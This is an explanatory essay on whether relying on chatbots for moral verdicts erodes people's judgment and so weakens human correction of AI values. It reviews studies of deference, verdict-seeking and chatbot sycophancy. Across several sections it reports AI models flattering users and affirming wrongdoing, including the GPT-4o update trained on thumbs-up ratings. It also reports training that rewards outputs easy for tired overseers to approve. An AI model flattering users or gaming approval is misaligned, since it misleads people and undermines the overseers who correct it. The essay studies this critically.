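# Loss of independent moral judgment and the human correction of AI values

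## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, computer systems that learn statistical patterns from enormous collections of text. People use them to write code and draft letters, and to ask whether they have treated a friend badly or whether a manager's criticism was fair. The companies that build chatbots try to give them decent values and rely on people to find where they have failed. Some philosophers and computer scientists worry that people who let an AI answer their moral questions may lose some of the judgment they need to notice when its answers are wrong. If their approval then shapes later systems, the errors could persist or grow.

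Parts of this worry are older than ChatGPT. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, defines moral de-skilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, an idea he credits to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. He warns that if people delegate enough decisions, very few may be able to tell when the AI is making mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is the fullest published version of the argument. It describes people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little instruction. The supervisors' skills fade and they begin to approve work carelessly, and those approvals help to train the next system. The paper is about oversight in general, though, and moral judgment may not work like the skill of reviewing an agent's code.

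### Five claims and one case

Unaided moral judgment is a person's ability to notice what matters morally in a case and reach a reasoned verdict without AI help. Value correction is finding that an AI system's moral outputs are wrong and changing the system accordingly. The argument that loss of the one endangers the other has five steps:

1. People routinely ask AI systems for moral verdicts.
2. They often defer to those verdicts, which means adopting them because the AI gave them and not because its reasons convinced.
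3. Deference erodes unaided moral judgment.
4. Eroded judgment lowers the detection rate for moral errors, that is, the share of wrong AI answers that a reviewer marks as wrong.
5. The resulting approval enters training, and the next model keeps or enlarges the errors and invites more reliance.

In an invented case, Ruth works at a pharmacy that gives vaccinations. Her colleague Owen is supposed to log the vaccine fridge's temperature twice a day, but Ruth has noticed that he fills in the whole week's figures on Friday afternoon. She likes Owen, and his father is ill. She explains all this to a chatbot and asks whether she would be wrong to report him. The chatbot's answer is kind and sounds sensible. It treats the question as a conflict between loyalty and the rules, dwells on the strain Owen is under, and recommends that she talk to him privately and not report him if he promises to stop.

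That would be fine advice for many office disputes, but here it leaves out the people with the most at stake, the patients who may already have had doses from a fridge that nobody was monitoring. Owen's promise does nothing for them, because nobody will go back and check the stock. Ruth's message contained every fact needed to see this, so the answer lacks moral attention rather than information. Ruth gives the answer a thumbs-up and goes to talk to Owen.

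Ruth's question is a clear instance of claim 1, but not every moral conversation with a chatbot would be. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) defines oracle use as asking an AI to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or wording, rather than material for the person's own thinking. In the paper's example, someone who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is requesting a verdict, while someone who asks "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" still has to reach their own. If Ruth had asked what to consider before reporting a colleague, she would have used AI on a moral problem without asking it to settle the matter.

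Asking a system is also different from deferring to it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) distinguishes delegating an inquiry from offloading a belief. A person who delegates the inquiry lets the system gather arguments but makes the final judgment, while a person who offloads the belief endorses a claim mainly because the system endorsed it. One way to tell which Ruth did is to imagine that the system had given the opposite answer in the same warm tone. If she would have accepted that answer just as readily, her belief did not depend on the reasons. Deferring can be sensible. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that children defer to parents. A person with poor judgment and a good adviser may well act better by deferring. Claim 2 describes a habit, and whether that habit does harm depends on the claims that follow.

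The third claim concerns change over time. Suppose Ruth takes her moral questions to the chatbot for two years and mostly gets good answers. According to the essay *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, each success may make the assistant look more reliable and the user's own judgment seem less worth exercising, so the user delegates more and practises less. On this account, the habit grows because the advice is good, and a chatbot that gave obviously bad advice would be less of a threat. Then one Saturday, a different colleague asks Ruth to countersign a stock check that neither of them has done. Customers are waiting and she doesn't have a phone to hand. She thinks about how awkward it would be to refuse, not about the patients, and she signs.

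That lapse on its own does not show that Ruth's judgment has eroded, because many people who have never used a chatbot would also have signed. Claim 3 is about the difference between what Ruth does now and what she would have done if she had worked through two years of such questions herself. The word "erodes" does not cover a related problem, which is failure to acquire judgment in the first place. An eighteen-year-old trainee who has taken every dilemma to a chatbot since school may have no judgment to lose, because the AI did the practice that would have built it. That trainee will be no better than Ruth at spotting what an answer leaves out.

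Back at home, Ruth reads another answer with a missing party and sees nothing wrong, which is claim 4. To use invented numbers again, she might once have caught 12 of every 20 such answers, a detection rate of 60 percent, and now catch 6. Claim 4 doesn't automatically follow from claim 3, because people can often recognise a bad answer that they could not have improved on, just as diners who cannot cook can tell when a meal is burnt. Ruth may have become slow at working out verdicts but still be quick to notice a poor one. An omission is harder to notice than burnt food, however, because she has to think of the patients to see that they are missing.

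Claim 5 requires that Ruth's approval reach and influence the developer's training process, that the next model preserve or worsen the fault, and that people rely on that model more than on its predecessor. Mitchell and colleagues describe a mechanism for agents. An alert supervisor may scrutinise a plan and withhold approval, while a tired one accepts any fluent rationale. If the developer counts approval from either as success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The moral counterpart would be a chatbot that increasingly leaves out inconvenient third parties, because answers without them are more pleasant to read and get more thumbs-up.

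### How developers train an assistant, and why it needs correcting

Whether Ruth's tap on a button can do anything like this depends on how a chatbot comes to have values. The process starts with pretraining, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts a model until it is good at predicting what comes next in a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue a sermon, a political pamphlet or a threatening letter. It has absorbed moral talk of every kind, but nothing in pretraining specifies which of it the model should act on.

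Further training narrows the range. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores reflect several things, including whether a response is correct and safe and whether users like it.

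Human comparisons are one source of such scores. People choose the better of several answers, and their recorded choices are called preference data. Developers commonly use this data to train a second model, called a preference model, whose scores are then used in place of people's. Written principles are another source. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, and OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Developers can use AI-generated feedback to apply such principles in training. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses the constitution to produce practice conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses, which can help train later versions. Sharma and colleagues still give human feedback a central role.

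Developers shape a model's values indirectly, by rewarding outputs, and then have to infer from further outputs what the model has learned. The lesson can be broader than they intended. Anthropic gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good. The model may generalise from this to putting its own protection ahead of the user's needs. The company calls AI training "far from perfect", accepts that a given version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and wants people to be able to identify and correct these before they spread.

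The training might also work but teach the wrong principles. Anthropic expects parts of its document to look misguided in retrospect, perhaps deeply so. A model that faithfully followed a mistaken principle would pass every test based on that principle, so someone has to notice the mistake using judgment that did not come from the document. In Ruth's case, the fault might come from a decent instruction about compassion in workplace conflicts, and a developer who had not thought of absent third parties would not have tested how the model treats them.

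### Over-reliance, atrophy and value shift

When Ruth approves a bad answer, at least three different things could have gone wrong with her, and people discussing AI and human judgment often confuse them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) separates them in its analysis of AI decision support.

Over-reliance is following AI output that one could have recognised as wrong, so it requires no loss of ability. Ruth's first thumbs-up, before the two years of habit, was probably over-reliance, because a minute's thought about who uses the fridge would have shown her the gap. Buijsman and colleagues trace the difficulty to missing warning signs. A damaged shovel looks and feels damaged, pilots learn what each cockpit light means, and radiologists can see when a patient has moved during a scan. AI output mostly lacks such signals. An answer that leaves out the patients looks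 just like a complete one, so users cannot easily tell when to stop trusting the output and start checking it.

Atrophy, also called deskilling, is the decline of an ability through lack of use. Many such declines are harmless. Sharma and colleagues mention navigation by the stars, which hardly anyone misses now that satellites can provide a ship's position. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only where a person needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Moral judgment is clearly such a skill. People also need it to check the AI's moral answers, whereas a sailor who can't navigate by the stars can still check a satellite position against the coastline.

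Value shift is a change in the verdicts a person reaches, with the ability to reason left intact. In a different version of the Saturday scene, Ruth thinks of the patients at once, weighs them, and concludes that a colleague's trust counts for more than a small risk to strangers. She would once have rejected this view, but two years of answers leaning the same way have moved her to it, and she can defend it fluently. Guingrich and colleagues distinguish such a change from a single act of deference by whether the adopted belief persists and keeps guiding thought and action in new settings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a close fit with a user's values may increase the risk, because people are more likely to trust an assistant that respects their values, and that trust gives it more influence over what those values become.

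People often revise their values in conversation, and Ruth may have heard good reasons to change hers, so a change of this kind is not always a corruption. For over-reliance and atrophy, a "wrong" answer can simply be one that Ruth herself would reject if she thought it through properly, which requires no theory of moral truth. That test fails for value shift, because Ruth would be judging the answer by her changed values. Buijsman and colleagues propose a modest condition, that a person should at least be able to become aware of the shift and so judge whether it fits who they are. They consider lost competence the easier problem, since a person can sometimes regain it once the AI is gone, while altered values are harder to detect and repair. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that much research on AI values still tries to match systems to human preferences as they are, although the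 systems help form those preferences. If Ruth's standards have moved towards the chatbot's, a developer cannot treat a better match with her as evidence that the chatbot is right.

An observer could learn a good deal by watching Ruth judge a case alone. If she notices the patients and refuses to sign, yet keeps approving answers that omit them, she over-relies. If she misses them but agrees at once when someone points them out, she still has her values but has lost the ability to notice (or never had it, which only her past could show). If she notices them but discounts them, and would not have done so before, her values have shifted.

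Any one of these is enough to defeat correction. An error gets through if a capable reviewer does not look for it, if a diligent one cannot find it, or if a reviewer finds it and approves. Refuting claim 3 therefore need not refute the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five claims had an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were. The whole chain would then have about a 33 percent chance of being true, but it is only one route to the conclusion. Over-reliance can replace claims 3 and 4 without any erosion, and value shift does not strictly need deference, since a person can be argued into a worse view by reasons that seemed convincing. Proof that moral skills fade would not alone establish the conclusion, because it would not show that anyone had stopped checking or that the fading mattered to training. Every route requires that correction depend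 on the people whose judgment the AI has affected.

### Who does the correcting

The "humans" who correct AI values are several groups that use different means and differ in how exposed they are to losing independent moral judgment.

Users such as Ruth rate answers, complain and sometimes leave. Paid raters compare answers, usually under instructions. Auditors, whether a company's own testers or outside evaluators, look for faults. The people who draft written principles decide what counts as a fault. The public acts more slowly, through the press, the law and its general sense of what is tolerable. More than one of these groups played a part when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in late April 2025. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy, to the point of fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts.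 The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By OpenAI's account, the standard tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company sided with the users and launched the update. Within days, partly because of further user feedback, OpenAI began restoring the older version.

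The episode partly supports claim 5, since OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the one that had been limiting sycophancy. It does not support claim 3, because users can enjoy flattery without their judgment having faded. Correction was late but quick, and it worked because some of the people involved judged answers by something other than whether they liked them.

So the argument may hold for some correctors and fail for others. It fits users best, because they bring their own dilemmas to the chatbot, and it matters for training to the extent that developers give weight to users' ratings. Paid raters are a mixed case, since their instructions may keep them attentive, but they may also use chatbots for advice at home, or even to do the rating. How they are selected is a separate problem. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) criticises current methods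 for pooling the preferences of unrepresentative samples, and a small or lopsided pool of raters could pass on a shared blind spot that a broader pool would have exposed. Auditors who work through hard cases every day get the practice that Ruth gives up, and may keep their skill while the public loses its own. But few people would then have that skill, and a public that saw nothing wrong with the chatbot's answers would have little reason to press a company to act on the auditors' findings.

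The people who write an AI's principles seem the least likely to lose their independent moral judgment, because they are a small group who argue over moral questions for a living. But even they do not work entirely apart from the systems they correct. Anthropic names Amanda Askell as the primary author of Claude's constitution, credits Joe Carlsmith and several other colleagues, and lists Claude models among the contributors.

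## How often do people ask AI to settle moral questions?

Ruth regularly takes her moral questions to a chatbot, and the argument requires many people to do the same. Published figures on how common this is vary widely because researchers have counted different things. When people bring a moral question to a chatbot, they ask for a verdict in over 90 percent of their requests. People hand over their moral judgment wholesale in fewer than one in a thousand of all conversations. Both figures can be true, and the argument depends on how often people do something between asking for a single verdict and handing over their judgment entirely.

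### How people word the question

Cheng and colleagues sorted personal and subjective requests by the task the user wanted done. For each of four tasks, they paired an oracle role with one that leaves the judgment to the user.

| Task | AI as oracle | AI as an aid to thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: suggests several ways to read the text |
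| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: explains how different people might see the boundary |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: lists ways of finding a goal |
| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: improves a draft the user has written |

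Moral verdicts mostly fall under the Evaluator role, but that role also includes predictions about how things will turn out, which may have nothing to do with morality. Some moral questions also fall outside it. When Ruth asked whether she would be wrong to report Owen, she was asking for an evaluation. If she had typed "Should I report him?", she would have been asking for a decision.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the roles. Two human experts labelled 219 of the same messages, and they agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other. The classification counted only explicit requests, so it probably understates how often people seek moral verdicts from AI. It leaves out someone who describes a quarrel without asking for a verdict, though that person may well be hoping for one.

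Cheng and colleagues applied it to two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT models from February 2023 to May 2024. From 1.8 million English conversations, the team kept 60,376 prompts with some personal or subjective element, and 18 percent of those fitted one of the eight roles, or roughly one prompt for every 160 conversations. In ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection of 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote in 2026, the share was 38 percent. Neither collection is a representative sample of the public (WildChat overrepresents heavy users, many of them writing fiction), but in both, most prompts are not personal questions.

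When people did ask for a normative judgment, over 90 percent of the requests in each collection took the oracle form, compared with 44 to 56 percent of requests for help with choosing or writing. So people often ask a chatbot for options when deciding what to do, but rarely ask it for considerations when they want to know whether something was right.

This is easy to overinterpret, because people also ask friends questions like "Was I unfair to her?", and few would ask a friend to list the factors that bear on fairness. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 520 Americans discussed a decision they were unsure about. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, though it was an AI in both cases. Oracle requests made up 20.0 percent of messages to the acknowledged AI and 11.1 percent of messages to the supposed human. In opening messages, however,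 the rates were 29.7 and 26.4 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap opened later, when the partner's style of reply could have influenced what people asked next. Requests for decisions accounted for most of the gap, as one would expect from the topics.

Asking for a verdict is therefore partly just ordinary speech, but an AI tends to reply differently than a friend would. A friend may well ask, "What did you actually say to her?" Language models rarely ask clarifying questions, as Cheng and colleagues note from earlier research, and tend to fill in the missing details and commit to an answer.

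### Is verdict-seeking on the rise?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that oracle use in general is increasing. For moral verdicts in particular their evidence is weaker than that headline suggests.

In WildChat, requests for evaluation grew as a share of subjective personal questions. The correlation with time was 0.55, where 0 means no trend and 1 means a perfectly steady rise. The p-value was 0.04, so chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 4 times in 100. Because the team tested eight roles, one such result could easily occur by chance. The rise was also not significant when measured as a share of all prompts in the sample. Only requests for interpretation rose significantly by that stricter measure.

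The WildChat data end in May 2024, and the people in them change over time. To follow the same people for longer, the team built a tool that let ChatGPT or Claude users donate an analysis of their chat histories without sharing the conversations. The team recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified because they had had more than 50 conversations and regularly used a chatbot for personal matters, and 52 of those finished. Their 140,834 messages run from December 2022 to August 2026.

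Among these donors, the oracle share of personal questions rose strongly over the period, with a correlation of 0.80. The decision-making and interpretation roles increased significantly, but evaluation did not. As a share of all messages, oracle use went from 7.3 to 13.0 percent, but this trend was not significant (p = 0.11). The starting figure is also unreliable because the first three months contain 82 messages from three people, compared with 23,714 messages from all 52 donors in the last three months.

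The best evidence that people are taking more moral questions to AI comes from a narrower analysis in the paper's appendix, which covers the two years to August 2026 and the two areas of life with the most personal questions. The odds that a message asked for an evaluation grew by about 49 percent a year in work and learning, and by about 31 percent a year in relationships and social life. But the data come from 52 people who already used chatbots for personal matters, and a few donors who sent many messages could account for much of the rise. Chatbots also changed over those years, and the logs don't show whether the rise came from changes in users or in the models, whose behaviour can itself prompt more oracle requests.

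### What people know about their own habits

Before the donors saw their results, Cheng and colleagues asked them which roles they used AI in and how often. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. The donors ranked decision-maker fourth, but it was the most common role in their data. Deliberator, in which the AI sets out considerations and leaves the decision to the user, came second in their rankings but second to last in their data.

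The survey's wording may explain some of this gap. It described the Deliberator role as helping the user "get more information to make a judgment". Someone who asked the AI about tenancy law before deciding whether a landlord was being fair could reasonably have ticked that role, while the classifier would have treated the message as a factual question. But the wording can't explain the whole gap, because 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate and 35 expressed surprise at it. One of them knew they used the AI a lot, but not that they were asking it what to think or do in two-thirds of their requests.

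When asked afterwards how their use of AI compared with the amount they wanted, 23 people said they used it more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right and 4 wanted more. The question covered AI use in general, and people answered it just after looking at charts of their own dependence, so the answers do not show that 23 people regretted asking for moral verdicts. On subjective personal questions, only 6 leaned towards wanting a chatbot to tell them what to do, while 22 leaned towards wanting help in reaching their own conclusion and the rest wanted an equal balance. People said they turned to AI mostly for convenience, because it was there when they needed it (81 percent) and was quicker or easier than asking a person (65 percent), though 58 percent said it seemed less judgmental.

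If people misjudge their own habits this badly, surveys of those habits can give only a rough idea of who seeks moral advice from AI. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked two samples of about 350 Americans, in March and September 2025, how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot. Answers ran from "never" to "once a day or more". People who prayed and attended services more often also reported asking AI for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, even though the Vatican has warned against substituting artifacts for God. The link remained after controlling for age, education, income, social status and politics, but it is modest, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11 percent of the variation between people.

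Religious people seem to ask AI more mainly because they seek moral advice more often in general. Zheng and colleagues averaged how often each person consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious. In separate tests, this average accounted for 81 percent of the link in the first sample and 66 percent in the second. Seeing AI as a legitimate moral authority explained a smaller part. Each survey covers a single point in time, so we cannot tell from them whether religious practice causes any of this.

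Zheng and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that AI advice supplements other advice rather than replaces it. That is mildly reassuring, because someone who also talks to a sister and a priest may hear what the chatbot left out. But the pattern does not settle whether AI replaces a person's own thinking. The survey listed "Yourself" as a source of moral advice, and this source matters most for the worry about fading judgment. The team left it out of the average because they were interested in outside guidance.

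### Wholesale delegation is rare

Sharma and colleagues looked for a more extreme pattern in a much larger sample, 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer site, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's value judgments, actions or beliefs about reality. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

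For value judgments, a conversation counts as mild if the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but stays in charge. It is moderate if the user regularly treats the AI as an arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically outsources moral judgment, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". Ruth's message about Owen would probably rate as mild. The measure was designed to detect reliance well beyond a single request for a verdict, so its low numbers don't contradict the 90 percent that Cheng and colleagues found.

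Severe cases involving value judgments made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would be between 10,000 and 100,000 cases a day. These rates are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's over 95 percent of the time, but on the four-level scale used, this counts rating a moderate case as severe as agreement.

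About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion. The rate was about 5 percent for both society and culture and healthcare and wellness, and below 1 percent for software development, which accounted for around 40 percent of all use. The 8 percent also includes conversations in which the AI confirmed people's suspicions or scripted their messages, so it doesn't measure how often people delegated moral judgments.

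In conversations rated moderate or severe for value judgments, nearly all users actively asked for verdicts, and few pushed back on the ones they got. The lack of pushback is weak evidence about users in general, because it is partly a result of how conversations were rated. Those in which the user argued with the chatbot were less likely to be rated moderate or severe. The summaries describe one group of users who kept asking about the same romantic relationship, over anything from 15 to more than 200 exchanges. They asked whether they had been wrong, whether something was manipulation and whether they had handled it correctly. Most conversations of this kind stayed at a steady level rather than escalating.

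Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of AI distorting a user's value judgments, though they confirmed distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that distorted value judgments are rare, because the method could confirm one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A user who sends a message the AI wrote and gets blocked may come back and complain, but no single event alerts a user whose sense of what a partner owes them has gradually shifted.

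In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common, including within the riskiest subjects. Users chose whether to leave a rating and tended to rate such conversations well, so the rise may partly reflect who was leaving ratings.

### Most users, a minority, or certain areas of life?

Asking AI for ordinary advice falls between requesting a single moral verdict and handing over moral judgment entirely. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and searched the remaining 639,000 or so for requests for personal guidance. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, about 6 percent of the conversations included such requests. Of these, 27 percent concerned health, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships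 and 11 percent personal finance. Relationship advice would then account for about 0.7 percent of conversations, and not all of it involves moral questions.

These are rates per conversation, but the argument is about people. A rate of 6 percent could mean that everyone asks for guidance now and then, or that a few people ask for little else. If every conversation had the same 6 percent chance of being about personal guidance, about 95 percent of users would have asked for some by their fiftieth conversation. A large share of users could therefore ask AI moral questions occasionally, even though such questions are a tiny part of its use.

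These studies suggest that only a minority of users routinely rely on a chatbot to settle moral questions. They do so mostly in certain areas of life, most clearly in relationships. Claim 1 holds in this narrower form, which is enough to put some people's judgment at risk but gives little reason to expect a general decline.

The risk to those people depends partly on how many moral questions they settle without AI, which chat logs don't show. Suppose Ruth takes two dilemmas a month to the chatbot and works through another twenty herself at the pharmacy counter, such as when a customer wants an early refill or a colleague wants a shift covered. She still gets plenty of practice. But if the two she takes to the chatbot are the only ones that would have required hard thought, she may be getting almost no practice.

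## Do people weigh AI moral advice or defer to it?

Claim 2 is that people who ask a chatbot for a moral verdict often accept the answer without thinking it over. The test for Ruth was whether she would have accepted the opposite answer just as readily. Psychologists can run this test on a group by giving people opposite advice at random and comparing their verdicts. They can't run it on one person, because nobody can consider the same question fresh twice.

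### Opposite advice on one dilemma

In a study published in 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested how ChatGPT's advice affects people's moral judgment. They used the bridge version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people think it would be wrong to push him. Soon after its release in late 2022, ChatGPT advised both for and against pushing him, depending on how the question was worded. The researchers showed each participant one of these answers. Of those who read ChatGPT's advice to push, 63 percent thought pushing was right, compared with 25 percent of those who read its advice not to.

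That left open whether people had found ChatGPT's arguments convincing. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a May 2023 experiment in which each participant read one transcript that recommended either pushing the stranger or leaving him alone. Some transcripts included an argument, and others gave only the sentence of advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unspecified "moral advisor". They analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who afterwards correctly identified both the advisor and the advice.

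| Named adviser | Argument included | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Including an argument with the advice made no detectable difference, whichever adviser was named. With ChatGPT as the adviser, the gap between the two groups was 43 percentage points with an argument and 54 without one. If anything, the advice had more effect without an argument, but the underlying differences were small enough to be due to chance.

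Random assignment should have made the two groups alike except for the advice they read. A gap of 54 points therefore means that, sampling error aside, at least 54 percent would have given whichever verdict ChatGPT recommended. ChatGPT's reasons can't have persuaded them, because they saw none.

This comes close to showing deference, but participants may have supplied their own reasons. The question in the transcript already mentioned sacrificing one person to save five, so those who read advice to push could work out the case for it, and those who read advice not to could recall that killing is wrong. Advice without reasons may just draw a torn person's attention to one side of the question. No group judged the case without advice, so the experiment can't show how many participants were already torn. The researchers also chose the bridge dilemma because advice had moved people surprisingly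 far on it before, so the 54 percent figure is a poor guide to ordinary moral questions.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take advice as an easy way out of a dilemma, because choosing between two bad options is distressing and a recommendation from any source brings relief. They also suggest that people justify their choice afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than followers of the "moral advisor" rated theirs, yet they found the same advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, when it came with an argument). The researchers suggest that people who couldn't attribute authority to a chatbot justified their choice by rating its advice as plausible instead. But people who expect little from a chatbot might also be pleasantly surprised by a competent paragraph, and the experiment did not measure distress or relief.

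One result suggests that escape can't be the whole explanation. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Regensburg, describes four studies of moral advice from AI and humans. In the last study, participants decided first, then received advice and decided again. They were much less likely to stand by a decision when the advice opposed it. Some may still have been uneasy about their choice, but they had already made it alone and no longer needed anyone to make it for them.

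### Do reasons make any difference?

Everyday problems produce a similar pattern. In the first of three studies, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both. In the second, participants interacted with a real model, and its persuasiveness did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they judged it. Remembering that a friend's last piece of advice was terrible gives a person some protection against the next one, but these participants seem to have responded to each answer without regard to the earlier ones.

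In the third study, the model defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, as in the bridge experiment. Absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive, although Landes and colleagues say only that they "may" have this effect.

If that last result holds, at least some participants were still checking the AI's reasons. Someone who adopts a verdict purely because the AI gave it would adopt it whatever reason the AI attached. An absurd reason can put people off only if they read it, see that it makes no sense and count this against the verdict.

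But people who reject only absurd advice can still accept a lot of flawed advice. Landes and colleagues describe the rule people seem to follow as "this advice seems good enough", and the advice from Ruth's chatbot would easily have met that standard. The problem was that it left something out, so she could have examined every reason the chatbot gave without finding anything absurd.

Reasons did matter in a Russian experiment that Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) report in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies of group pressure, giving 18 trolley-type dilemmas to 165 people in four groups. One group answered without outside influence. People in another joined a video call with six actors, most of whom answered before them. The other two groups heard recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. The voice gave one of these groups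 only answers, and for the other it added a sentence or two of ethical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers that went against common moral norms. The voice with reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, and clearly more than the voice without reasons.

The number of strange answers may explain why reasons helped here and not in the other studies. People can take a single unexplained verdict on a hard case as an opinion, but a dozen strange ones in one sitting look like a malfunction unless reasons come with them. In interviews, people who had heard only the answers called the AI soulless or undertrained. The study's conformity score is also hard to interpret, because it counts closeness to a set of reference answers as conformity, yet those answers supposedly came from the group without outside influence. Venerina and colleagues report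 no test of whether the other groups' scores differed from the uninfluenced group's, so their results can at best rank the three sources of influence.

The content of the advice also matters. In Wolff's first study, which used nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, deontological advice (to respect rules such as the one against killing) reliably increased deontological choices, while utilitarian advice (to bring about the best total outcome) had little effect. People who wanted only to be told what to do should have followed both. In 20 everyday dilemmas, however, altruistic and egoistic advice both influenced people's choices. Wolff concludes that people use advice mainly as a shortcut to save effort, but they evidently don't follow it regardless of what it says.

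People may also care about an adviser's reasons when deciding whom to ask. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a values questionnaire, then showed them three chatbots discussing everyday dilemmas. The first chatbot recommended the option that fit the person's values and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option. When people chose which chatbot they would ask, they picked the third 40 percent of the time, 8 to 10 percentage points more often than either other chatbot.

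This is only a mild preference, since picking at random would give each chatbot a third of the choices. The questionnaire also can't show which option a person would really have chosen. Still, the preference is some evidence against the idea that people just want to be told the verdict. It may mean that they are open to challenge from an adviser who shares their values, or equally that such an adviser can lead them to a verdict they would otherwise have rejected. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

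### Advice about people's own quarrels

Trolley problems involve strangers, whereas people usually come to a chatbot with a dispute of their own, and the chatbot often takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often this happens. On average, 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases.

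The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in one of four disputes adapted from the forum. They then read either a sycophantic reply that affirmed what they had done or a reply that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI that the team had set up either to validate them or to disapprove.

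In all three experiments, people who received the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they were in the right. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about 2 points in the first experiment, 1.5 in the second and 1 in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, by about 1.5 points in the first experiment and half a point in the live chats. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

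None of the experiments had a neutral reply for comparison, because the team found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticised people backing down rather than from flattered people becoming more certain. That would be hopeful, because it would mean a franker chatbot could help people see their own faults. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame, so some of those who declined to apologise may not have been at fault. In the other two experiments, the forum's verdict provides a standard, but it reflects the views of only one online community.

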